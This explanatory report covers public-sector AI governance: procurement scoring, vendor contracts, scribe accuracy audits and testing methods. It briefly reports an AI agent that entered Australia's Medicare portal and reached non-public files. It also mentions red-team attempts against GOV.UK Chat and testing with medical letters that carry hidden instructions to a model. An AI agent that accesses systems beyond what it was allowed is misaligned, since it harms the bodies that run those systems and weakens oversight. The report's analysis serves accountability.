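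The agent reached both public and non-public files. Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the portal holds statistics on matters such as spending, and that investigators did not believe the agent had seen any personal information (*Press conference*, 2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used documents released to parliament to reconstruct much of what followed. The dates below are Australian, so the breach falls on 19 June, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

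| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff see the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and report it to the national cyber security centre |
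| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
| 24 September | Albanese announces it and sets up a taskforce |
| 10 November | The government accepts all 18 recommendations of a rapid review |

OpenAI took 83 days to tell the Australian government about the breach, and its security team had known for at least 29 of those days. Albanese called both the delay and the use of a public mailbox unacceptable. The company apologised and promised its own Australian task force, as reported in The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

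Officials were also slow to pass the email on, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that the government's procedures worked well for malicious attacks but were not designed for an incident like this one. It recommended that the government consider requiring AI safety incidents to be reported within a fixed time.

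The Australian government plans to create an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report cyber incidents quickly or refusing independent checks of their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Officials will also consider making it a crime for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm. The government expects to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

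Albanese described the direct effects of the breach as minor, which seems fair on the evidence so far. But the usual safeguards for government AI would not have helped, because they apply to a department's own systems, and no department had chosen, bought or assessed the risks of this agent. A public body may now have to protect its services from other people's agents, including ones whose owners never meant to attack anybody.

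### Dependence on a few vendors

Services Australia appears to have learned of the breach only because OpenAI reported it. Departments that build services on a vendor's model depend on the vendor for much more, including warnings about faults and the quality of the answers.

When many departments use the same model, they share its faults. A model that tends to leave out exceptions could mislead people about tax, housing and benefits in the same week. One product can spread widely, as Copilot has, with 102 US federal uses running on it. Salahuddin and colleagues point out that a breach of a vendor's platform is also a breach of every government client on it. They add that established supply-chain security rules assume an organisation acquires software, but many departments now send live requests to a model on the vendor's computers.

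A vendor can also change or retire a model on its own schedule. Instructions that worked with the old version may work less well with the new one, and the department may not notice until people complain. Britain has no central record of which models its departments use, so after a bad update, ministers could not quickly tell which services to check.

GOV.UK Chat shows that a government can manage a change of model. It began with the technology behind ChatGPT and, according to *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), now runs on the same model as Anthropic's Claude chatbot. The government had its own data scientists and a way to measure accuracy, so it could check whether answers got better or worse. A department that relies on the vendor for both the model and the testing could not do this.

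Even the British team needed the vendor's help with safety. A minister, Baroness Lloyd, told Parliament in March 2026 that the team had worked with Anthropic and the AI Security Institute on safeguards against misuse and on red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Involving Anthropic was sensible because it knows the model best, but it has an interest in the result, so it matters that a public institute also took part.

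A department can also lose a system entirely if the vendor goes out of business, raises its price beyond the department's budget or falls out with the government. The disruption depends on whether the department has kept another way to provide the service. New York could switch off MyCity with little disruption because the ordinary website was still there. A benefits office that had replaced its caseworkers with an agent would have nobody to take over the claims.

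New York planned to build the wider MyCity portal with its own staff but didn't have enough of them, so it hired about 50 vendors. It had spent more than $100 million by October 2025. The responsible office rejected all seven of the auditors' recommendations but agreed that a larger in-house technical team would help it build knowledge and rely less on consultants.

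## Buying AI: what governments ask vendors to prove

A department has the most influence over a vendor before it signs the contract, while the vendor still wants the sale. Afterwards, it can usually insist only on what the contract requires. This matters most for public bodies with too few technical staff, such as the New York office behind MyCity.

Officials first write requirements, then decide what evidence bidders must supply and how many points it is worth. The contract determines whether the department can test the system later, whether the vendor can change it without warning, and how easily the department can leave the contract.

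A purchase can go wrong at any of these points. A requirement can specify accurate output without setting a limit on errors. Officials can accept self-attestation, a vendor's own statement that it meets a requirement, without asking for supporting evidence. They can also collect good evidence but give it too few points to affect the result much. After signing, an office may have the right to test the system but nobody who can run the test. It may also struggle to use its right to leave if only the vendor's software can read the records.

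### How Ontario scored its AI scribes

AI scribes record consultations and draft the medical notes. Ontario's health ministry wanted to make them available to doctors, nurse practitioners and therapists, so the province's purchasing agency, Supply Ontario, drew up a list of approved vendors. According to Supply Ontario's *Tender-20123*, the arrangement began on 27 April 2025 and runs for three years.

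The Auditor General of Ontario examined how Supply Ontario chose the vendors. Bidders first attested that their systems met certain requirements, such as having security controls and producing comprehensive notes. The agency then scored the remaining bids out of 530, required at least 371 points, and approved 20 vendors.

| Criterion | Maximum points | Average of approved vendors | Average as share of maximum |
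|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 | 86% |
| Privacy and legal controls, apart from bias | 120 | 83 | 69% |
| Bias controls | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| Security controls, apart from the next two rows | 63 | 45 | 71% |
| Threat and privacy assessments | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| Outside security audit | 20 | 7 | 35% |
| Accepting the standard contract | 53 | 47 | 89% |
| Format of notes, including multiple speakers | 47 | 43 | 91% |
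| Interface, training and price | 28 | 23 | 82% |
| Accuracy of notes | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Total | 530 | 405 | 76% |

Presence in Ontario, which included ownership, local partnerships and headquarters location, made up 30% of the score, and accuracy made up 4%. Vendors could earn more than twice as many points for accepting Supply Ontario's contract without changes as for producing accurate notes.

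Supply Ontario also set no minimum for any single criterion. A vendor that scored zero on all three security rows (93 points), accuracy (20) and bias (10), but got full marks on everything else, would have 407 points and pass with 36 to spare. A vendor with no presence in Ontario and full marks on everything else would have exactly 371 points, the pass mark, and would fail if it lost one more.

These are extreme cases, and the audit does not report that any vendor scored this way. But the average approved vendor could have scored zero for accuracy and still passed, with 393 points.

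The auditor recommended giving more weight to security, privacy, bias and accuracy. Supply Ontario refused, arguing that the weight was appropriate given the mandatory requirements in the first stage. That argument is weak because vendors passed the first stage by attesting to their own compliance, which nobody checked. The agency did agree to set minimum scores in future AI purchases. This change is probably more useful, since a vendor that fails a minimum can't make up for it with points for something else, such as a local head office.

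### The test on two recordings

To score accuracy, Supply Ontario gave every bidder the same two simulated recordings of conversations between a patient and a health professional. Each vendor ran them through its system and submitted the resulting notes. Medical professionals from two provincial health bodies then compared the notes with the recordings.

All 20 approved systems made mistakes. Nine invented information that nobody had discussed, such as a referral for therapy or a statement that there were "no masses found". Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six of those did so in both.

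The vendors produced these notes offline, with no evaluator watching. They signed a statement that the notes were unedited, but a vendor could have run a recording several times and submitted the best result. If any did, their systems would make even more mistakes in ordinary use than these notes show. But two recordings are too few to show how often a system makes each kind of mistake, and Supply Ontario did not compare the notes with ones written by doctors.

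A doctor who has just prescribed a drug may well notice if the note gives the wrong name. An omission is harder to spot because nothing on the page looks wrong, and a colleague who reads the note a year later has no way of knowing that the patient talked about depression. Doctors had guidance to check the notes, but the software did not have to make them confirm that they had. Supply Ontario has promised to work with vendors to find out whether future systems could require this confirmation.

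In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run*, Ontario doctors who use AI scribes argue that Supply Ontario's reliance on vendors' claims was a more important finding than the invented notes, which got most of the attention. They have a point about security, where the agency mostly took vendors at their word. But the agency did test accuracy, and it found serious faults. Those faults had almost no effect on the scores, with the average vendor losing only eight of 530 points for them.

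### Taking the vendor's word

Eleven of the 20 approved vendors supplied no outside audit report or security certificate, and five supplied no threat and privacy assessments. The usual audit report, a SOC 2 Type 2, gives an independent auditor's opinion on whether a company's security controls worked over a period of time. Bidders could give a date for supplying the documents instead of submitting them with the bid, and every vendor declared that it kept the necessary paperwork.

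When a vendor did send a report, the evaluators checked whether it had arrived on time and whether the auditor had noted any exceptions, but not whether it covered risks specific to AI. They also accepted vendors' statements that patient data stayed in Canada. They asked vendors to describe how they controlled bias but did not ask for test results, so a scribe that transcribes some accents poorly could have passed because of a well-written description.

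Self-attestation is cheap, and it has some value because a vendor that lies on a signed form may lose the contract or face a lawsuit. But an honest vendor can still be wrong about its product, particularly one it has never tested on patients with different accents. A lawsuit also comes too late to protect a patient whose records have leaked.

Supply Ontario says its current scribe contracts now require a SOC 2 Type 2 report every year. For future AI purchases, it will ask for bias test results and "consider" live demonstrations. Doctors can keep buying the 20 systems already on the list until April 2028, and Supply Ontario has not promised to retest them.

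A vendor's evidence is also of little use if the buyer ignores it. Ontario's Document Verification Service will use facial recognition to let people prove their identity online, and the province expects people to use it to access social assistance. The vendor's 2022 test covered 214 people, a group described in its own report as "too small" and not diverse enough to represent Canadians. A 2023 test of whether the system could detect fake faces covered only people aged 18 to 30 and 51 to 70.

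Ontario's rules require ministries to choose AI that has been tested on a wide range of users. The ministry responsible for the service had the vendor's reports but did not challenge these gaps, and in November 2025 it still had no plan for more representative tests. The audit did not measure whether the system rejects some groups more often than others, so this harm is possible but unproven. The ministry has since said that it is introducing the service in phases, testing it with diverse users and letting people prove their identity in person instead. The in-person option protects people the software fails to recognise, as long as they can get to an office.

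### What American contracts must say

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has tried to fix several of these problems through contract terms. Its memo *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025) applies to contracts that agencies put out to tender from the end of September 2025, and to older contracts when agencies renew or extend them. It does not cover the intelligence agencies or national security systems.

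Where they apply, a contract must include terms on:

- who owns the data and the software, with a permanent ban on using the agency's non-public data to train commercial models unless the agency explicitly agrees
- privacy
- protection against lock-in, for example through portable data, rights to code and clear prices
- the minimum practices for high-impact AI
- the agency's ability to monitor and evaluate the system regularly

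Agencies must test the systems on offer before choosing one, as far as practicable. When they evaluate a system independently, they must use their own test data, make it as similar as possible to the data in real use, and keep it from the vendor, which could otherwise adjust its product to pass. Under this rule, an Ontario-style test would use recordings that the vendor could not study or run repeatedly in private.

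The memorandum lets an agency leave the testing to the vendor, but the agency must monitor the work closely and get results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, if practicable. An agency with few technical staff will be tempted to do this, but it is also the least able to tell whether the vendor's test was any good. The contract can't stop officials from sharing the results inside the agency, but the memorandum doesn't similarly protect an agency that wants to publish them.

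The weakest terms in OMB's guidance concern updates. OMB only encourages agencies to make vendors meet a performance standard before releasing a new version, or return to the old one if the new one falls short. Agencies "should consider" requiring advance notice of new features. A benefits office could therefore test a model thoroughly, sign a contract that follows every mandatory rule, and find a few months later that the vendor has replaced the model.

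A second memorandum, M-26-04, covers language models. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) carries out an executive order by President Trump called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It says models should be truthful, acknowledge uncertainty and avoid favouring an ideology. Agencies must ask vendors for four things:

- a policy on acceptable uses
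- a summary of the model, system or data, which often includes known risks and test scores
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report outputs that break the principles

An agency can also ask about training, built-in instructions, bias tests and changes made by a reseller, depending on how it plans to use the model. OMB tells agencies to make the relevant requirements material to payment, so they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a problem. The same requests apply when the language model is part of another product, so a federal hospital buying an AI scribe would have to make them too.

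These documents are useful, but they mostly describe the model in general, not how accurately it answers questions about a particular agency's rules. A critique on Lawfare, a US legal website, objects that vendors can evaluate themselves and that existing contracts get a "free pass". The first objection is fair, but the second is slightly overstated, because OMB tells agencies to add the terms to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending them. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB renews it.

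The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the US government, has since set stricter requirements for updates. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes a contract clause that took effect on 19 October. The clause requires vendors to report within seven days any material change that makes a language model significantly more biased, less truthful or less safe. It also lets the government run its own automated tests of the model and suspend its use at any time.

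The clause also covers AI in document and office software. M-25-22 exempts common commercial products that merely have some AI built in, such as a word processor that suggests text. Covering them is sensible because staff could use the same software to summarise a benefits claim.

Seven days gives a vendor little time to report a change, but a chatbot that answers thousands of questions a day could give a lot of bad advice before the agency hears about it. The deadline also helps only if the vendor notices that the model has got worse, so agencies still need to rerun their own tests after updates.

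Leaving a contract can be expensive even when the vendor is at fault. The clause caps what a vendor must pay towards shutting down its system at 25% of the value of the affected order. If an agency cancels a $4 million order for cause and spends $1.5 million removing the system, it can recover at most $1 million from the vendor. Agencies therefore have more reason to settle early who holds the records and in what format.

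### What the NHS asks of an AI scribe

The English health service also buys AI scribes, but it leaves more of the checking than Ontario does to the hospital or surgery that will use them. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* requires the buyer to appoint a clinical safety officer, list the ways the scribe could harm patients and write a case for why it is safe enough. The supplier must also produce its own safety case. The buyer also assesses data protection, checks that the product works for people with different accents, and makes sure clinicians approve the output before anyone acts on it.

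Once the scribe is in use, the buyer must collect and analyse monitoring data independently of the supplier. Pilots can last up to four months, and suppliers must follow all the rules during them. This prevents free trials from quietly becoming permanent, which is a common way for suppliers to enter public services.

NHS England also keeps a national register of scribe suppliers, but suppliers certify themselves and NHS England checks only that they have completed the paperwork. NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* listed 30 suppliers and stated that the local organisation is responsible for all assurance. A small surgery may not have anyone who can judge a supplier's safety case, though it can ask its regional health board for help.

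The Ontario auditor cited England as a better example because the NHS told its organisations to use only scribes registered as Class I medical devices, the lowest-risk category. That rule has since changed. In July 2026 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), which explains that a scribe is not a medical device if its maker intends it only to transcribe or summarise a conversation for a clinician to review. A scribe is still a medical device if it suggests diagnoses or orders tests without a clinician's approval.

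The maker's stated purpose can determine whether a product counts as a medical device. In one of the MHRA's examples, an AI scribe that only writes summaries counts as one because its marketing says that it "guides diagnosis", and it would not count without that claim.

The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* argues that summarising involves judgement, because the software selects what is important enough to include. The Ontario results support this, since 17 of the 20 scribes left out something important about a patient's mental health. Under the new guidance, a tool that only summarised in this way would not be a medical device in England.

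Losing Class I status has a limited effect, since outside certification is compulsory only from the next class up. But it does remove the maker's legal duty to monitor the product after sale and report serious incidents to the regulator, so hospitals have to secure similar information through the contract. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter sent the same day, told boards to make sure their contracts include rights to monitor performance, audit compliance and manage changes, including updates to the supplier's model.

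The NHS also wants scribes to connect directly to electronic patient records, which prevents staff from pasting a note into the wrong patient's file. But a closely connected system can be harder to replace. The guidance therefore asks buyers to look for common data standards and easy migration, so that a hospital can change supplier without rebuilding its records.

### Do strict demands shut out small suppliers?

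Suppliers often object that requirements like these favour large companies. A start-up may have an excellent AI scribe but no compliance department, and a SOC 2 Type 2 report takes time because the auditor has to see the controls working. A small company that builds on another company's language model may also be unable to say how that model was trained. OMB acknowledges that what a reseller can disclose depends on the developer's cooperation.

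PSC (2026), an association of US government contractors, asked GSA to phase in its clause and reduce burdens that could fall more heavily on some suppliers than others. In Britain, techUK, which represents the technology industry, welcomed the clarity of the new MHRA guidance in *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026).

GSA addressed some of the objections but kept its right to test. Its final clause does not cover AI that a contractor uses only internally, and its obligations extend to subcontractors only if they handle government data. The limit on subcontractors is a reasonable way to reduce the burden, because a subcontractor that never sees a claimant's records has little need for rules on protecting them.

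The objection is much stronger for paperwork than for testing. A government can pay for the recordings and the medical evaluators itself, as Ontario did, so that a small company needs only a working product. Such a test may help the company compete, because a large rival can't make up for inaccurate notes with more certificates. Governments could also give new companies a fixed period to complete a security audit, provided that the companies handle no real patient data until the audit is done.

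A government may still want to support local firms. Canada hopes to be an "anchor customer" for its AI companies, and M-25-22 tells US agencies to favour American AI. Ontario could have done this without risking safety by setting minimum scores for security, accuracy and bias, then ranking the vendors that passed by local presence. A minimum of 12 out of 20 for accuracy would probably have excluded some of the approved vendors, since 12 was their average, and a rule against any error would have excluded all of them.

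Requirements that leave too few products on the approved list could also push buyers towards worse products. Ontario's health providers don't have to buy from the list, so they can choose a scribe that nobody in government has examined. In September 2024, before the list existed, an unapproved transcription tool recorded a discussion of patients at an Ontario hospital and automatically sent the notes to current and former staff.

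## Testing a system before wide use

A doctor who picks an AI scribe from an approved list still doesn't know how well it will work with their patients. A department that has just signed a contract is in much the same position. American and Canadian rules require testing before launch, but the department decides how many cases to test and what result is good enough.

Suppose a benefits office wants a language model to summarise the medical evidence in disability claims. It could begin with model benchmarks, then test the model on past claims, attack it deliberately, and run it alongside staff without showing them its output. None of these tests can change the outcome of a claim. A limited pilot, a controlled comparison and a staged release come later and usually involve real decisions. Faults are easier to fix early, but some appear only when staff start to rely on the output.

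### Tests that affect nobody's claim

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method of scoring them. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) introduces guidance from an international network on tests that score each answer without direct human judgement. Another language model often marks the answers, so officials can compare many models cheaply. A medical benchmark could help the benefits office reject a weak model, but it couldn't show whether a strong one can read a badly scanned letter or pick out the symptoms that matter under the benefit's rules.

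The Singapore AI Safety Institute has written advice on testing a whole system instead of the model alone. According to a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute, this involves a realistic test environment, representative data, and measures of both the result and how the system reached it. Testers can combine fixed rules, language models and human reviewers to score the system.

The benefits office can do much of this testing with its own past claims. Experienced caseworkers write down what a good summary of each file must include, and testers check the model's summaries against those notes. Because these claims have already been decided, nobody loses money if the model leaves out a diagnosis. But old files don't include people who gave up before applying, and some rules may have changed since.

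Testers should also try to make the system fail. During two public pilots of GOV.UK Chat, there were 508 attempts to trick the chatbot into giving an inappropriate or harmful answer, and the Government Digital Service says its safeguards stopped all of them. This is encouraging, although a skilled attacker might try a method that wasn't among them. The benefits office would need its own attacks, such as medical letters with hidden instructions to the model. These tests can reveal a weakness, but they can't show how often ordinary claims go wrong, because testers choose difficult cases on purpose.

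### How many test cases are enough?

If a government office tests a system on 300 representative claims and finds no serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be about 1%. At that rate, a million claims would produce about 10,000 serious errors.

The calculation starts with an unknown failure rate, *p*. The chance that one case goes well is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* independent cases all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident, testers look for the failure rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

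(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When *p* is small, the solution is close to −ln(0.05) ÷ *n*, which is about 3 ÷ *n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Cases tested, with no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The true failure rate may be far below the upper bound, but the test can't show that it is. A single failure in 300 cases raises the bound to about 1.6%. For very small samples, testers need the exact formula, which gives an upper bound of 78% for two cases with no failures, so even a perfect result on Ontario's two scribe recordings would have shown very little.

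The rule works only if the cases resemble real use and are independent of each other. Three hundred claims from one clinic, all typed by the same secretary, may share the same easy features. Someone also has to recognise each failure, which is hard if the system has left something out. And the result applies only to the version tested.

A test can also show good overall results and still miss a serious problem for a small group. If 1% of claimants use an interpreter, a representative sample of 3,000 claims will include only about 30 of theirs. If the test finds no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1% for everyone together but about 10% for claimants with interpreters. To lower their bound to 1%, the office needs 300 of their claims. Selecting those deliberately is much easier than drawing about 30,000 claims at random. The office then has to give the interpreter claims less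 weight when it calculates the overall rate, because they make up a larger share of the sample than of all claims.

Officials have to judge what failure rate is acceptable for each use. One bad summary in 100 may be tolerable for meeting minutes, where somebody will probably notice the error, but not for a disability claim that could be denied because of it. Officials should also find out how often their own staff make the same mistake.

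### From a silent run to a limited pilot

In a silent run, the software processes live claims while caseworkers decide them as usual, without seeing its output. The office compares the results afterwards. This exposes the system to current scans, spelling mistakes and unusual illnesses. It also gives the office a record of what staff did without the software, which Amsterdam lacked in its pilot.

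When the software and the caseworker disagree, an expert has to review the case to decide which was right. The expert also has to review some cases where they agreed, since both might be wrong. A silent run can't show what caseworkers will do once they see the summaries, such as whether they will stop reading the medical letters.

A limited pilot is an early test in which a few staff use the tool for real work. The British Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers pilots of two tools between May and December 2024. One summarised interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. The other searched for official information about conditions in an applicant's country. Staff had to open the full country document before using it in a decision.

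The summarising pilot had two eight-week phases. Sixty officials used the tool in the first and 45 in the second, with a comparison group of 15 each time. They logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. Officials with a summary spent 23 minutes (32%) less on the transcript. In the other pilot, the 50 officials with the search tool spent an average of 37 minutes less per case than the 30 without it.

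The Home Office measured errors as well as time. Technical specialists read every summary before the officials did and removed 9% of them because they were inaccurate or incomplete. Reviewers later checked a sample of asylum decisions and found that those made with each tool met the quality standard about as often as those made without it.

Specialists removed the faulty 9% of summaries before officials saw them, so the pilot tested a better product than officials would get without that check. This makes the other results less reassuring. The pilot can't show whether an official would notice that a summary had left out an account of torture, and the 23-minute figure covers only officials' time, not the time specialists spent checking.

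The pilot was too small to compare results for every group. A nationality that made up 3% of the 334 cases would have had only about ten cases. The Home Office found no significant difference for the most common nationality and said it would need to keep monitoring the others. The time savings are fairly rough estimates, since the officials recorded their own times and the Home Office chose the offices because they were available.

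The campaign group Open Rights Group reports in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026) that both tools are now used in every asylum decision. It found that error rates were higher in later spot checks than in the pilot, and that Home Office experts had checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July. If that is right, the department dropped most of the checking that had protected applicants during the pilot. The Home Office minister Norris (2026), in *Asylum*, told Parliament that officials cannot use the summarising tool to decide a claim. That restriction is useful, but a summary can still influence which parts of the transcript an official rereads.

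### What a comparison group can reveal

In a controlled comparison, staff handle some cases with the tool and similar cases without it. The cases that get the tool should be chosen at random, because otherwise the most enthusiastic staff may end up with it and make it look better than it is.

*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial like this with Colorado's unemployment benefit agency. When a worker and an employer give different accounts of why a job ended, an adjudicator sends them follow-up questions. The researchers built a tool that suggested topics and drafted the questions. Eight adjudicators then worked on 200 past claims, with the tool in some weeks and without it in others. Which they did first was chosen at random. Six reviewers compared the drafts in pairs without knowing whether AI had helped write them.

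Drafting took an average of four seconds less with the tool, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Questionnaires drafted with it were slightly longer, with 4.3 questions on average instead of 3.8, but reviewers showed no clear preference for them. All eight adjudicators still said the tool was useful.

A simple before-and-after study would have made the software look much better. Reviewers preferred the model's unedited drafts to the questions the agency had originally sent in 54% of 90 comparisons, and preferred the originals in 31%. But they also preferred the drafts that adjudicators wrote without AI during the trial to the originals, by 56% to 26%. These adjudicators may have been better than average. They also had no backlog to clear and knew they were in a study. Without a comparison group, the agency could have credited the software with an improvement that came from giving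 people more time.

Two adjudicators wrote clearly better drafts with the tool, and caught up with colleagues whose unaided work had been stronger. The agency might benefit more from giving it to less experienced staff, though two people are too few to be sure. The tool used a small open model that could run inside the state's own systems, and a newer model might do better. The trial measured the questions rather than the final decisions, so it can't show whether more claimants would have received the right benefit.

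Trials of office assistants often rely on staff to report how much time they save. According to a UK government press release, *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks*, more than 20,000 civil servants took part in a trial that saved the equivalent of nearly two working weeks per person a year. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) covers a trial with 3,549 staff and uses surveys of users and a comparison group. Markson (2026), in *Copilot trial*, reports that the average saving was 19 minutes a day. But the trial included only central office roles, so it provides little evidence of how Copilot would affect work in a jobcentre.

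The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) measures time savings more carefully. The department gave out 1,000 licences, about 70% to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff, and analysed diaries from 300 people. If someone didn't use Copilot's output, or did a task only because Copilot was available, analysts counted the time spent as a loss. They also watched six people do set tasks with Copilot and five do them without it, and an analyst marked the results without knowing who had used Copilot.

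In a UK government department's trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, most uses saved a little time, and 72% of the people who kept diaries were satisfied. The department found no evidence that Copilot had made it more productive. Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost* reports that, in the observed tasks, Copilot users wrote emails and summarised reports faster and better than non-users, but quality and accuracy varied by task. Eleven people are far too few to estimate how often Copilot makes a serious mistake.

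Usage logs can help check what staff report. In the UK's *AI coding assistant trial*, people gave the tools an average satisfaction score of 6.6 out of 10, while logs for one tool showed that users accepted only 15.8% of the lines of code it suggested. Randomised trials provide stronger evidence. In one such trial, the Central Bank of Ireland gave 143 staff a document task and a data task, and registered the trial in advance so that the researchers couldn't quietly change what they were looking for. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) reports that AI can significantly improve performance, though the benefit depends on the circumstances.

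### Releasing a system in stages

Even a good trial is small compared with a national service. In a staged release, a department gives the system to a limited group, looks at the results and decides whether to add more people.

The Government Digital Service tested GOV.UK Chat with 10,136 people on the web, then with 641 people in its app, before opening it to app users more widely. In the web pilot, the team noticed that some people phrased questions so ambiguously that Chat gave no answer, a problem that a fixed set of well-written test questions might never have exposed. Before the app pilot, the team enabled Chat to ask a clarifying question.

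A pilot can still miss rare faults, and adding users improves the test only if somebody checks enough of the extra answers. Suppose one answer in 10,000 contains a dangerous mistake. The app pilot, with 2,670 questions, would have had about a 23% chance of producing at least one, and the web pilot, with 23,838 questions, about a 91% chance. But the team scored only 1,084 of the web answers by hand. If it chose them at random, it had roughly a 10% chance of reading a faulty one.

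Departments should decide before each stage what result would make them stop, ideally before a minister announces the next one.

### Hidden risks in the office

Government Communications' *The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit* (2025) is a guide to finding problems that come from how an organisation uses an AI tool. The team that wrote it, based in the UK Cabinet Office, also developed Assist, an AI tool for government communicators in more than 200 organisations.

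Two of the team's imagined cases describe problems that could happen even if the model had passed every test. In one, an analyst with an urgent briefing copies text from an AI tool after a quick look for obvious mistakes, and colleagues cite false information from it before anyone notices. In the other, a manager cuts jobs because staff now have AI assistants, and those who remain can't keep up with the work that still needs a person.

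The guide sorts hidden risks into six categories:

- **Quality assurance:** staff use inaccurate or mediocre output.
- **Task-tool mismatch:** people use the tool for something it does badly.
- **Perceptions, emotions and signalling:** staff fear for their jobs, for example, or the public loses trust.
- **Workflow and organisational challenges:** the tool might take away the easy tasks and leave people with exhausting ones.
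- **Ethics:** its use leads to discrimination or breaks legal or ethical standards.
- **Human connection and overreliance:** the organisation removes people from work where they are still needed.

To find the risks in Assist, the team brought together engineers, behavioural scientists, trainers and others. They surveyed and interviewed users and read a random sample of anonymised early prompts. Many people were using Assist to summarise documents and draft communications plans, so the team asked whether it did those tasks well and what would happen if many more people used it for them.

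The team identified more than 100 possible risks, ranked them by likelihood and severity, and cut the list to 33. It assigned each category of risk to one person, worked out how to track the main risks with data such as login rates and staff surveys, and planned responses such as compulsory training and ready-made prompts. The team still meets for 45 minutes every fortnight to review the list, and adds or removes risks as it learns more.

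The benefits office could use the same method to ask what caseworkers will do at five o'clock on a Friday with six summaries left to check. The guide is unusually practical on questions like this. But the team that built Assist also ranked its risks, and the team gives no figures showing that its training or prompts reduced mistakes. It counts low uptake as a risk, which makes sense for a department that wants value for money but could distract a team from harm to the public. Low uptake may be protecting claimants if staff avoid a tool because its summaries are poor.

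### Is the public body ready?

A system can work well and still be wrong for an office that has nobody to act on its results. Institutional readiness means that the public body has the data, legal basis, staff and oversight to use a system responsibly. Legara, Jose and Martinez (2026), in *Beyond Model Readiness*, propose assessing it separately for each system, before any wider rollout. Their framework has five parts:

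| Part | What the public body needs | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional and operational fit | Clear authority to approve or stop the system, trained operators, and a workflow and timetable that suit it | The rollout stalls or disrupts front-line work |
| Data | Representative data that it can lawfully obtain and keep up to date | A promising model has never seen many of the people it will assess |
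| Human oversight | Qualified reviewers who can overrule the system and refer people for help | Review exists only on paper |
| Money | A budget for running, maintaining and retraining the system after the pilot | The system decays or closes when project funding ends |
| Law and regulation | A legal basis for using the data, consent where required, and a way to challenge results | The body has to delay, restrict or suspend the system |

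The readiness assessment determines whether a public body is unready, or is ready for internal validation, a limited pilot or broader deployment. Legara and colleagues want technical staff, compliance experts, front-line operators and an outside reviewer to make the assessment before a pilot and revisit it before each expansion.

Their evidence comes from two projects in a large public school system. The first estimates children's body measurements from photographs, to find pupils who may need a health referral. The developers had an early model within two months, but then needed more than six months to get approval and access to collect data at more schools, and had to work around the school calendar. The system has reached about a dozen schools, and wider use depends partly on better data and on having somewhere to send the children it identifies.

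The second project analyses recordings of children reading aloud for signs of learning difficulties. The team switched to it because the data for its original project didn't exist. Before any broad rollout, internal reviewers demanded a comparison with existing screening, limits on who could see a child's risk score, protection against stigmatising labels and a formal route to help. A test of the speech model would have covered only the comparison.

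These cases are good evidence that readiness can decide what happens to a project, but they do little to show that the framework predicts success, because Legara and colleagues derived its five parts from the same two cases and neither system has reached full use. They acknowledge that they have not validated the framework, and they set no pass marks. They call all five parts necessary but accept that some gaps might only limit a system to a pilot. An office that badly wants a system could use that flexibility to excuse almost any gap.

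The benefits office could still learn a lot from the question about oversight. If a summary leaves out a diagnosis, someone needs both the medical knowledge to notice and the time to reopen the file.

### Should police wait for better evidence?

In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) argue that British police should prefer tools built for one task and pause operational use of general-purpose models until there is evidence about how those models behave in police work.

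The developers of a face-matching tool have to define a correct match, collect labelled examples and measure errors. They can also compare error rates by age or ethnicity. Much of the safety work is therefore part of building the tool. But an officer can create a new use for a general-purpose model by writing a prompt, and nobody has to define a right answer first.

Errors in ordinary prose are also harder to measure, because a summary can mislead by what it leaves out. Bias can appear in word choice, such as when the model describes one person as "aggressive" and another as "distressed". If an officer asks the model to explain an answer, the explanation may not match how the model reached it.

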